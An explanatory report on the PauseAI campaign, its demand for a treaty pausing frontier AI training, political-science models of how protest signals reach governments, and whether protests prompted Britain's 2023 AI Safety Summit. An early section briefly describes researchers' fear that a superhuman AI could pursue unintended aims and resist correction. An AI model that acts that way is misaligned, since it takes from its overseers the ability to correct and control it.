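# Public protest and government AI policy: PauseAI, the AI summits and the evidence on influence

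## What is PauseAI, and why did it ask governments for a summit?

PauseAI is an international campaign that calls on governments to halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until developers can show that they are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members hold street protests, write to politicians and meet them. From its first weeks, the campaign asked governments to hold an international summit on the dangers of AI. Britain announced one within weeks of the first protests and hosted it at Bletchley Park that November. PauseAI draws attention to the timing, but timing alone cannot show that the protests influenced the decision.

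"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on many subjects, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as spotting cancer in medical images. Developers train a model by having computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's output improves. The amount of computation used in training roughly indicates how powerful the model will be, so proposals for a halt often set their limits in units of computation. In March 2023 the frontier model was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, and models have become much more capable since then.

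Developers train AI models rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot fully explain or predict the result. Some researchers fear that a system much more capable than people could pursue aims its makers never intended, resist correction and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. The alignment problem is the task of making a system reliably pursue the intended aims. Other scientists regard the whole scenario as hype. Estimates of the danger vary enormously and rest more on judgement than measurement. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September 2026 after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

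### From a letter to the laboratories to a campaign aimed at governments

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. FLI is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

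FLI asked for a voluntary pause that would be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, FLI said governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". It explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) why it wanted all the laboratories to stop together. It believed that they would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

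No such commitment followed. Some critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, thought FLI had emphasized a science-fiction scenario over harms that AI was already causing. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, declined to sign because he did not think that asking one particular group to pause would solve the problem. Meindertsma's campaign started from a similar objection but concluded that campaigners should go to governments, which could compel all the companies to pause.

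Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) in *Fortune*, he put his job as head of a software firm on hold to start the campaign, and the FLI letter inspired its name. PauseAI's first public action, according to its *About Us* page, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that May. The campaigners chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was, in their view, in a race with Google and Anthropic in which safety came second.

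PauseAI held the Brussels protest at Microsoft but addressed its demand to governments. Its press release said volunteers would "urge governments to discuss the dangers of AI at a summit conference" and closed by calling on "our governments" to organise one (PauseAI, 2023). On the same page, PauseAI singled out the European Union and did not mention Britain. It also described a demonstration that month at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, as a protest "to demand a summit to pause AI development". The summit was therefore an explicit demand from the start, not one PauseAI adopted afterwards to claim a success. These statements do not show whether anyone in the British government noticed the demand.

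### The argument from a pause to a summit

PauseAI's reasoning has changed little since 2023. It runs as follows:

1. No company can afford to stop alone, because its rivals would carry on and overtake it.
2. No country can afford to stop alone, because other countries would gain the economic and strategic advantage it gave up.
3. A lasting halt therefore has to bind the competing countries together, and that takes a treaty.
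4. Governments have to meet in order to negotiate a treaty, so the campaign should first persuade one of them to host a summit.

In its Brussels press release, PauseAI called for an "international solution" and a summit, but did not mention the treaty that connected them. *Why we need AI Safety Summits* explains that step and recalls that PauseAI's primary goal had been to convince a single government to organise such a meeting. This goal made sense for a tiny group, because a few volunteers could conceivably persuade one government to send out invitations but had no hope of persuading every major power to stop training frontier models.

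How much a summit can achieve depends on what the competitors want. If every laboratory and government would rather see all of them stop than all of them race, each mainly needs assurance that the others will stop too, and a meeting can provide much of that. But if some would rather win the race than end it, talks will achieve little, and a treaty will hold only with inspections and penalties. FLI took the hopeful view of the laboratories. PauseAI is more pessimistic about politicians. It argues in its *Theory of Change* that many do not know enough about the risks, and that those who did "might still not want to slow down AI development" because of what their countries stand to gain. This is a serious difficulty for the argument for a summit, since politicians would have to sign any treaty.

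PauseAI answers partly with precedents: the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on toxic pollutants, and the treaty ban on blinding laser weapons. These cases show that governments can agree to give up a dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence on whether governments will give up one that they expect to decide economic and military leadership. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and agreement on controlling them came more slowly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces nuclear control to separate agreements: one that set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the START arms-reduction treaty of 1991. Much of that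 work took place in standing committees over many years. A summit can begin such a process, but it can also produce a declaration and nothing further.

PauseAI's own documents are not entirely consistent on whether a pause requires a summit. PauseAI wrote on its summit page that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit", but *Theory of Change* offers a second route, through the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use for large training runs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of these firms stopped, the whole industry would have to, so campaigners can also lobby the firms and the few governments with power over them. PauseAI (2024) did not expect any country to halt for long by itself, but it held that individual countries, above all the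 United States, "can and should" do so at once.

PauseAI thinks politicians will open treaty negotiations only when there is public awareness, public support and, ultimately, a sense of responsibility among politicians themselves. It expects protests to raise that awareness and bring in recruits, and thinks even small ones can attract good press coverage because the subject is new. Volunteers then email and meet politicians to ask them to put AI risk on the agenda.

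### What PauseAI proposes now

PauseAI's central demand has become broader and less tied to a date. In October 2024 it wanted a halt to training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". By February 2025, when GPT-4 was no longer a useful marker, PauseAI (2025) was calling for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". That September it removed "temporary" from its public statement because some readers had taken the word as a prediction that the safety problem would soon be solved. The statement now calls for an international treaty that pauses the training of such systems "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic ...".

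The 2024 proposal has the most detail on how this would work. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty that set up an AI safety agency on the model of the IAEA. Developers would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggested a billion parameters, and again before releasing one. Far above that level came the pause itself. Nobody could train a general model unless its safety could be guaranteed if the model met any one of three conditions:

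- it had more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, a thousand times the suggested threshold for approval;
- its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a computer performs;
- its developers expected it to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

Inspectors would enforce the rules by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and encouraging whistleblowers. Narrow systems would escape the ban.

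Some of PauseAI's proposals went beyond a temporary pause. It accepted that the alignment problem might prove unsolvable, in which case the halt would be permanent. It also expected the cost of training to keep falling until someone could build a dangerous model on consumer hardware, so it asked governments to consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and even limiting progress in computer chips. A treaty that policed a handful of companies would then have to cover ordinary research and manufacturing too.

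The British chapter has added ideas about who would hold power under such a system. Its mid-2026 review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, described an International AI Safety Agency that would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman AI, which would give countries that feared being left out a way to bargain for a share of the benefits. The chapter generally leaves the text of a treaty to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

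PauseAI's programme still includes a summit. By September 2026 its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, wanted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to announce a "pause treaty summit". But Fournes has also called the pause a means to an end. He says the campaign's real purpose is to build a large body of citizens who understand the risk and would support other strong measures too, and that it organises around the pause because a movement needs one clear demand.

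### Organisation and money

Meindertsma began building PauseAI in an online chat forum on Discord, and for its first two years it was largely a network of volunteers. It had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries by September 2025, and more than 15 national groups by mid-2026. In a short news report, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) reported that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026.

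PauseAI Global, which coordinates the campaign, has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Fournes, a former AI engineer, took over as its leader in the winter of 2025–26, and Meindertsma now chairs the board. The organisation has since become a federation. National chapters such as PauseAI UK adopt a common mission and code of conduct, choose most of their own activities and increasingly raise their own money.

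PauseAI US is a separate organisation outside this arrangement. It is led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and collaborates with the other chapters only informally, according to the British chapter's review. It is easy to confuse with PauseAI because they share a name and PauseAI lists Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters.

By its own account, PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began funding PauseAI in 2025, which allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid posts, and was its largest single funder by April 2026, as Goldman reported. FLI has also recommended a separate $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, according to its *PauseAI US* (2026). FLI wrote the pause letter and now helps to pay for the protests that grew out of it. It also tries to influence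 governments directly and, by Fournes's figure, spent $17 million in 2024. Anyone who credits PauseAI with a change in policy has to separate its effect from that of FLI, a much richer ally.

### Other groups in the field

Campaign for AI Safety was a small group, active from 2023, that also pressed for a halt to developing more powerful AI. ControlAI briefs legislators and promotes policy proposals on extinction risk, with a budget that Fournes puts at about ten times PauseAI's. Two former PauseAI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, launched the American group Stop AI in 2024 to pursue civil disobedience. PauseAI rejects civil disobedience that breaks the law. Pull the Plug is a British grassroots movement that campaigns against the present harms of AI, including surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage from data centres. It wants regulation and democratic control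 of the technology.

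## How could a protest change what a government pays attention to?

A protest can change what a government pays attention to, what a proposal says, what is formally decided or what happens afterwards, and success with one does not guarantee the rest. A government pays attention when ministers ask for briefings on a matter they had ignored, or when officials start to hold meetings about it. The content of a proposal includes, for example, whether a summit's planners put a treaty on the programme or only voluntary promises by companies. The formal decision is the announcement, vote or signature. Someone then has to carry it out, and a government can neglect or reverse it.

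When PauseAI first demanded a summit, it was asking mainly for attention, whereas a working treaty would need all four. A government could grant the summit and use it to promote its own AI industry. In *Demonstrating Power*, the political scientists Wouters and Walgrave (2017) describe similar steps for a single politician, who has to find an issue important, agree with the protesters at least in part, and intend to act on it. The first step matters because politicians receive far more information than they can attend to.

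### Through the news

A march reaches few people directly. Reporters have to cover it, readers have to notice the coverage, and enough of them have to start ranking AI among the issues they care about. Politicians then learn of this change from polls, letters and the news. Some politicians may react sooner, because they worry about what voters who now ignore an issue will think once they hear about it.

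Any of these steps can fail. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, and the BBC and *MIT Technology Review* covered the march. PauseAI also counts it as a success that several newspapers illustrated articles about public worry over AI with pictures of its placards. But those articles were about a worry that already existed, so the pictures are better evidence that PauseAI made the worry visible than that PauseAI created it.

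PauseAI's British chapter puts little weight on this route. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it leaves mass persuasion largely to other organisations and expects public alarm to come mostly from progress in AI itself. It sees its job as organising people who are already worried.

### As a sign of what voters want

Politicians who want to be re-elected need to know what voters think, and they are usually unsure. A demonstration gives them some clues: how many people care, who they are, how much they care and what they want. Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, grouped the impressions that protesters try to give under four headings, which he abbreviated to WUNC:

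- worthiness, as when marchers dress neatly and behave soberly, or bring clergy and mothers with children;
- unity, as when they wear matching badges, march in ranks or sing together;
- numbers, as when they fill streets or collect signatures;
- commitment, as when they turn out in bad weather, make visible sacrifices or resist repression.

Protesters partly stage their displays of WUNC (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment). Wouters and Walgrave point out that a group with majority support wants politicians to see its size accurately, but a minority wants to look more popular than it is. Politicians therefore have reason to distrust these displays and need some part of them to be hard to fake.

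The political scientist Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, argues that protest can inform a leader because it takes time and effort, so people who hardly care stay at home. Some people with extreme preferences, who may be peaceful and reasonable but are set on one outcome, turn out regardless of what they privately know because they want to push the leader their way. The leader therefore learns little from their presence and gets real information only from the moderates who take the trouble to come. A rational leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout to estimate how many moderates came, and changes policy only if that estimate passes a threshold.

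A minister can learn more from 300 people on the street than from 30,000 signatures on an online petition, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the minister wants to know how many voters are worried enough about AI to let it decide their vote, and has narrowed the answer to either 20,000 or 200,000. Another 3 million people are slightly worried.

Signing an online petition takes seconds, so people who are only slightly worried do it too. If one person in a hundred signs, the slightly worried add 30,000 signatures. The seriously worried add 200 if there are 20,000 of them and 2,000 if there are 200,000, so the total is either 30,200 or 32,000. The minister can't tell from the total how many people are seriously worried, because one popular post linking to the petition could easily change it by more than the 1,800 difference.

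Now the campaign holds a march on a wet Saturday. The slightly worried stay at home, and 15 in every 10,000 of the seriously worried come. That makes 30 marchers if the smaller figure for seriously worried voters is right and 300 if the larger one is. The minister counts 300 and can be fairly sure that the larger figure is right. The petition drew a hundred times as many people, but it is weaker evidence of serious worry because nearly as many would have signed if few voters had been seriously worried.

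Change the assumptions slightly and the same 300 people tell the minister nothing:

- If 270 of them are dedicated members who would come to any protest, only 30 others remain, exactly as the smaller figure predicts.
- If the campaign is so well organised that it can bring out 150 in every 10,000 seriously worried people, then 20,000 of them are enough to produce 300 marchers. A minister who does not know the rate cannot work back from the crowd to the electorate.
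- If the organisers pay for travel and put on a free concert, the slightly worried will come too, and the march becomes more like the petition.
- If good polls have already settled the question, the march adds nothing to them.

The minister may also draw the right conclusion and still do nothing, believing that the party cannot lose many seats over 200,000 voters spread across the country. In Lohmann's terms, the estimate is below the threshold.

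Lohmann (1995) argued in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* that people who stay at home count as evidence too. If 30,000 people sign a petition and 300 of them march, the minister also learns that 29,700 did not think marching was worth their time. Marching is also harder for some people than for others. In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, Gause (2020) developed a formal theory in which legislators give more support to protesters with few resources than to better-off ones, and found evidence for it in American congressional votes from the 1990s. By the same logic, a march by well-paid professionals with free weekends should impress a minister less than an equally large march by people who lose a day's wages.

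A small turnout is harder to interpret than it looks. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) used a toy model of ten people who can overturn a regime if at least three of them act. Success is worth 1 to each person. Anyone who acts loses a private amount between 0 and 1, and each person acts only if that loss is below some cut-off, *c*. Acting is worthwhile only if exactly two of the other nine also act, since otherwise one more person makes no difference. The chance of that is 36*c*²(1−*c*)⁷, which must equal *c* in equilibrium. This is true when *c* is 0, about 0.036 or about 0.28. So the same ten people, with the same grievance and the same potential losses, might each have a 0%, 4% or 28% chance of acting, depending only on what they expect of one another.

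East Germany had no mass demonstrations between 1953 and 1989. Then more than 300,000 people protested in Leipzig on a single Monday in November 1989. The earlier lack of protest had not meant that people were content. But East Germans had much more to fear from protesting than Londoners do, so a small crowd in London is better evidence that few people care strongly.

In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) studied protests as a way to pool information scattered among citizens, and showed that the pooling fails if each informed citizen's information is too imprecise, however many of them there are. Most people know whether AI worries them, but have little private information about whether a future system could escape human control. A large march could therefore teach a minister a lot about voters but almost nothing about the technology.

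### As cover for politicians who already agree

Some politicians may accept the case for a pause but keep quiet about it. A protest could make it less risky for them to speak up. Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares them to fund managers, whose clients forgive losses when the whole market falls but leave if the manager alone loses money on an unusual bet. A politician who is the first to talk about human extinction takes a similar risk. The risk is smaller if many respectable people already say the same in public, and each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

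PauseAI's main example comes from its February 2026 conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the parliament (MEP), agreed with the campaign's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI has also given a stronger version, in which an MEP said that she "could not act without public support", which would make that support necessary rather than just helpful. Both versions come from the campaigners, who have an interest in showing that public support matters. A politician may also say she needs more public support as a polite way to avoid promising anything. Still, the episode is some evidence that at least one sympathetic politician felt she lacked public support.

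A protest can make it politically safer for a government to take up an issue, but so can a letter signed by famous scientists, such as the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, or another head of government who speaks first.

### Readiness for a policy window

Pressure that achieves nothing for years can suddenly matter when events change. The usual account comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, Kingdon wanted to understand policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. He described three mostly independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think need action, perhaps because of an accident or an alarming report. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have been working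 on. The politics stream includes the public mood, changes of government and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a brief chance for someone to join the three.

Most windows of opportunity for policy change close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Attention often moves to another problem before officials have time to develop a solution, so one has to exist beforehand. Policy entrepreneurs are people who promote a proposal and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem. Cairney's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017) describes how they frame a problem, keep a solution ready, and act when policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Some work in public, as advocates and lobbyists do, while others work less visibly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls analysts, academics and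 researchers "hidden" policy entrepreneurs.

Protesters can help define a problem and add to political pressure, but they seldom write detailed policy. They may also take advantage of an opportunity that someone else created. If a startling new model makes ministers anxious in the same month that campaigners call for a summit, the campaigners will have been well prepared and lucky, and the summit might have happened without them.

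PauseAI UK says that if a serious but survivable AI accident opened such a window, its volunteers would contact every major British newspaper to get the idea of a global pause into the coverage, and would protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations. PauseAI Global has built a rapid-response system for these moments, and by mid-2026 had used it once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Volunteers said the messages helped them understand and explain the news. This tested communication within the movement, and is little evidence of whether the movement can influence a government.

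### How PauseAI thinks it has influence

PauseAI set out its theory most fully in mid-2026, in an appeal for funds. It argued that policy experts already give politicians good briefings and workable proposals, but that no organised group of voters demands that politicians act on them. PauseAI wants to organise voters to make that demand. Without it, an MEP might believe everything in a briefing and still do nothing, because she would have to take on an industry that her government is courting, and none of her constituents has written to her about it.

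PauseAI draws on Bill Moyer, an American strategist of social movements, who thought a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Reformers work inside institutions, where they brief officials and draft policy. Rebels force the issue into public view through defiance. Change agents organise ordinary people and gradually win over the majority. PauseAI casts itself as a change agent, but expects most people to take it for a rebel because it holds protests. It says it protests to show how large and serious its support is. It also worries that the public will confuse it with angrier groups, which is one form of what researchers call the radical flank effect. PauseAI accepts that Moyer's scheme is only a rule of thumb.

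PauseAI thinks an international pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical plan, and the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action. It thinks it can help with the mandate, the political will and the response to a crisis, and it leaves elite agreement and the technical plan mostly to experts and policy organisations.

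PauseAI notes that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong political constituency behind it, which is a counterexample to the idea that treaties need a public movement. It argues that companies and states have much stronger reasons to pursue AI than they had to pursue cloning, so somebody has to push back harder. This is plausible, but it also means that the pressure would have to be very large.

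### Would a politician see many voters behind a small protest?

The weakest premise in PauseAI's account, and one it depends on, is that politicians will see protesters as representing a much larger group of people who share their concern. PauseAI says that concern about AI is widespread but almost entirely unorganised. If so, each marcher might represent thousands of voters, but a minister has no way of knowing how many, and the concerns people report to pollsters may never affect how they vote.

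Some of PauseAI's methods also reduce the effort supporters have to make, which weakens the signal to politicians. PauseAI argues that letters from constituents impress politicians because the writers took time to find out whom to contact and what to say. Yet its online tool lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. The British chapter likes to hold protests around the same time as conferences, because people sign up more readily for a speaker event and can then register for the protest too. This is sensible organising, but a politician who knew about it would have reason to give the turnout less weight.

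PauseAI's reading on recruitment cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Applicants who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their organising experience and their ties to other participants, rather than in the strength of their convictions. If the same holds for AI protests, turnout depends heavily on how well connected a campaign's supporters are, and it could double because of better organisation even if no more voters were worried than before.

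About half of the 300 people on the February 2026 march came with PauseAI, which wanted a pause, and about half came with Pull the Plug. PauseAI reports that at the assembly afterwards, people who had joined because of AI's present harms came to support a pause on their own. A minister watching the news would have seen a mixed crowd but not this shift towards a pause.

The size is also modest by researchers' standards. Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians fictional news reports in which the small demonstration had about 500 people and the large one more than 5,000. Numbers and unity persuaded the politicians most. The reports also described the large turnout as more than expected and the small one as less. Expectations may work in PauseAI's favour, because by mid-2025 its biggest British protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. A politician who had noticed that would have found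 a turnout of 300 surprising, and the 1,000 of November 2026 more so.

Many of PauseAI UK's members had never campaigned for anything before. In Lohmann's model, a politician who knew this would give them more weight than seasoned activists who turn out for everything. PauseAI UK also has a plan that depends less on guesses about the national electorate. It wants every member of parliament (MP) to have 20 volunteers in the constituency who write to the office and attend the same meeting. Twenty votes may not decide an election, but the MP can see that these people are local voters, which makes them harder to dismiss than the same number of strangers at a march.

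The chapter also describes a hypothetical march of a million people. By its estimate, attendance has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years, and few trends of this kind last so long. The scenario therefore relies on an AI disaster to draw the crowds. For now, PauseAI's protests are much better evidence of a committed group that will keep protesting than of a large bloc of voters.

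### Five tests of influence

Researchers often use process tracing to work out whether protesters influenced a particular decision. They list the steps that must have happened if the claim is true, look for the evidence each step should have left, and ask whether another explanation fits that evidence better. The evidence they look for depends on the route by which the protest may have had influence. If it worked through the news, there should have been coverage and a rise in public concern before ministers acted. If it made it politically safer for politicians to speak up, some of them should have cited public support when they did. Five tests apply to every route.

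Timing is the first thing to check because it is the easiest. To have prompted a plan, a protest must have come before officials began work on it, which may have been months before the announcement. A protest held between those dates could still have affected the plan's content.

Contact means that the people who made the decision knew about the protest or its demands, directly or through someone else. Letters, meetings, press summaries and diaries can establish this. Failing either of these tests nearly rules out a claim of influence, but passing both is only weak evidence for it, because ministers hear many demands every week and ignore most of them.

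Participants' testimony about why they acted is most valuable when it goes against their own interest. Campaigners gain donors and recruits by claiming a victory, and ministers may not want to admit that they gave way to protesters. A private note from the time, in which an official gives the protests as a reason for a decision, would be stronger evidence than either side's later recollections. The lack of such a note is weaker evidence that the protests had no influence, because officials do not write everything down.

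Ruling out other causes is often the hardest part of judging whether a protest influenced AI policy, because so much happens at once. Scientists issue warnings, companies lobby, richer campaign groups brief officials and new models come out. PauseAI UK expects its membership to grow as AI improves. If better AI both leads more people to protest and worries ministers, protests and government action on AI will increase together even if neither affects the other.

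The last test is what the government would have done without the protest. Nobody can observe this directly, but it can help to compare what the government did with, for example, what happened in a country that had the same news and no protests, or with plans that officials had drafted before the protest. A protest might also have only a partial effect, such as bringing a decision forward by a month or adding a paragraph to a declaration that governments would have signed anyway.

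## Did protest lead Britain to call the 2023 AI Safety Summit?

PauseAI wrote that its "primary goal" had been to convince one government to organise a summit, and that Britain announced one "5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". It did not say outright that the protest caused the announcement, but many readers will infer that it did. PauseAI did have that goal, but the five-week figure is wrong.

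The UK government announced the summit on 7 June 2023 (*UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Five weeks earlier was 3 May, but PauseAI's list of its protests has nothing near that date. The earliest entry is a series of pickets outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May, which began 19 days before the announcement. Elsewhere PauseAI gives its first public action as the Brussels protest of 23 May, 15 days before the announcement. Whoever gave the figure of five weeks may have counted from the founding of the campaign. Volpicelli (2023) reported in Politico's *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* that it had started about a month before the Brussels protest.

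A gap of 19 days makes the claim weaker than a gap of five weeks would, though it looks more striking. In that time the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would have had to hear of the protests, take them seriously and decide to hold a summit, and his officials would have had to prepare an announcement.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI releases GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its pause letter. The British government publishes a white paper on AI. |
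| April | Twelve MEPs call for a global AI summit. The investor Ian Hogarth warns of a race to "God-like AI". Britain sets up an AI taskforce. |
| 19–22 May | Protesters picket Google DeepMind in London. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, meet in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. |
| 23 May | PauseAI protests at Microsoft's office in Brussels. |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Students picket a talk by OpenAI's chief executive at University College London (UCL). |
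| 30 May | AI scientists and executives publish a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. |
| 3 June | PauseAI protests at the United Nations building in New York. |
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit. |
| 8 June | PauseAI holds a protest in Parliament Square aimed at Sunak. |

The Parliament Square protest, the first on PauseAI's list to target the British government, took place the day after Britain announced the summit. PauseAI's own press release said the announcement had come "yesterday". Any influence on the decision must therefore have come from the handful of protests in late May, which had other targets.

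### Who could have noticed the May protests?

Volpicelli counted five people outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. The campaign's online group had about 140 members, and Meindertsma said most of them had a background in AI safety or worked in technology. One of the five worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to human survival, and another was a robotics student. By Lohmann's reasoning, a minister would have learned almost nothing about the electorate from five such committed people.

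Meindertsma had also arranged to meet an official from a European commissioner's private office on the day of the protest, but the meeting was postponed. The attempt was sensible and shows that PauseAI was seeking access to governments as well as publicity, but the European Commission had no part in deciding what Britain would do.

The London pickets took place much closer to Downing Street. The organisers planned two outside Google DeepMind, on the Friday and the following Monday, and hoped to bring up to 30 people to the first. PauseAI has described the demonstration as a demand for a summit, but the aims the organisers published beforehand were a global moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, public awareness, a growing movement, and social pressure on Google DeepMind and other companies. Sunak was in Japan for the G7 for much of that weekend.

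News of the pickets could still have reached the government indirectly. The organisers planned to hand leaflets to staff at Google DeepMind, whose head, Demis Hassabis, met Sunak on 24 May. They also planned to spend the weekend outside a London conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is partly devoted to preventing human extinction. Some people connected with the movement were advising officials on AI and could have passed on the news. But Hassabis and the people at the conference had been discussing the possible dangers of AI for years, so they did not need the protesters to alert them.

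Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could have told Sunak about the UCL protest, but no published account of their meeting suggests that he did. Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, a newsletter for *Fortune*, reported that students had picketed a talk by Altman at UCL. They wanted OpenAI to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, until scientists knew how to make it safe. PauseAI lists the protest under 24 May, the day Altman visited Downing Street, and marks it as "not officially PauseAI".

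The press noticed the protests. Volpicelli's report was out by 24 May, and Kahn wrote two days later that there were signs of a grassroots movement. This was remarkable coverage for a campaign with 140 people in its chat group, but it probably came too late to matter, because according to Sunak he had decided by 25 May to hold a summit.

### A summit was already on the table

European politicians asked for a global AI summit a month before PauseAI first protested outside an office. *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), a letter from twelve members of the parliament, asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Joe Biden, the American president, to convene one. The summit would agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. The letter also asked the officials running the regular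 EU–US talks on trade and technology to settle a draft agenda. It dates from Monday 17 April, according to the Inquirer's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI* (2023).

All twelve lawmakers were working on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and they came from parties of the left, centre and right. They wrote that they had taken note of the FLI letter and shared some of its concerns, though they found parts of it alarmist. The link between a campaign and politicians is unusually well documented here, because FLI published its letter in March and the lawmakers cited it in April when they called for a summit. However, they asked for principles rather than the pause FLI had requested.

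The MEPs' letter weakens PauseAI's claim because it shows that people other than activists had already called for a summit. It does not show where Sunak got the idea. The letter never mentioned Britain, and no one has produced evidence that it influenced Downing Street. One guess is that Sunak saw an opportunity to act before Brussels and Washington did.

Others were calling for different kinds of international action at the same time. Altman wanted an international agency to govern the most powerful models, and Kahn reported that Microsoft backed the idea in the week of the Brussels protest. The G7 governments agreed at Hiroshima to set up a forum on AI. By late May, a prime minister who wanted international action on AI had plenty of proposals to choose from, and a summit was the easiest to arrange quickly.

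### What changed Sunak's mind?

In March the government did not seem worried. Its white paper described existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as high in impact but low in probability, then moved on to other topics. By 9 June, about ten weeks later, Sunak had gone from being "overwhelmingly optimistic" about AI to talking about such risks, according to The Guardian's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit* (2023).

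An obvious explanation for the summit is progress in AI itself. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, and GPT-4 was a clear improvement on it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak appointed as one of his two representatives for the summit, gave this explanation to MPs six days after it ended. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said Sunak had observed that existing systems surprised even the people who made them. OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about $60 million on training GPT-4. Clifford expected investment in the next models, due in 2024, to be 10 to 100 times that amount, and nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. Governments therefore had a reason to meet before the end of 2023.

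Clifford made a similar point in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, where he attributed much of what happened that year to Sunak's belief that there was only a limited time to act. He is not an ideal witness to the decision to hold the summit, because he worked on it for only the ten weeks before it took place. He must therefore have started in about late August, well after Sunak had decided. He had been involved with the government's AI work before then, though, and TIME credits him with helping to design the taskforce in the spring.

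Warnings from respected people made the danger harder to dismiss. Hogarth argued in a *Financial Times* essay in April that the race between AI companies could destroy humanity. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. Sunak responded that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter.

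The government also referred to the statement near the top of its summit announcement, saying that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity. This is good evidence that ministers knew of the statement and found it useful, but weaker evidence that it prompted the summit. If Sunak had already decided by 25 May to hold the summit, he could have used the statement on 7 June to justify a plan he was going to announce anyway.

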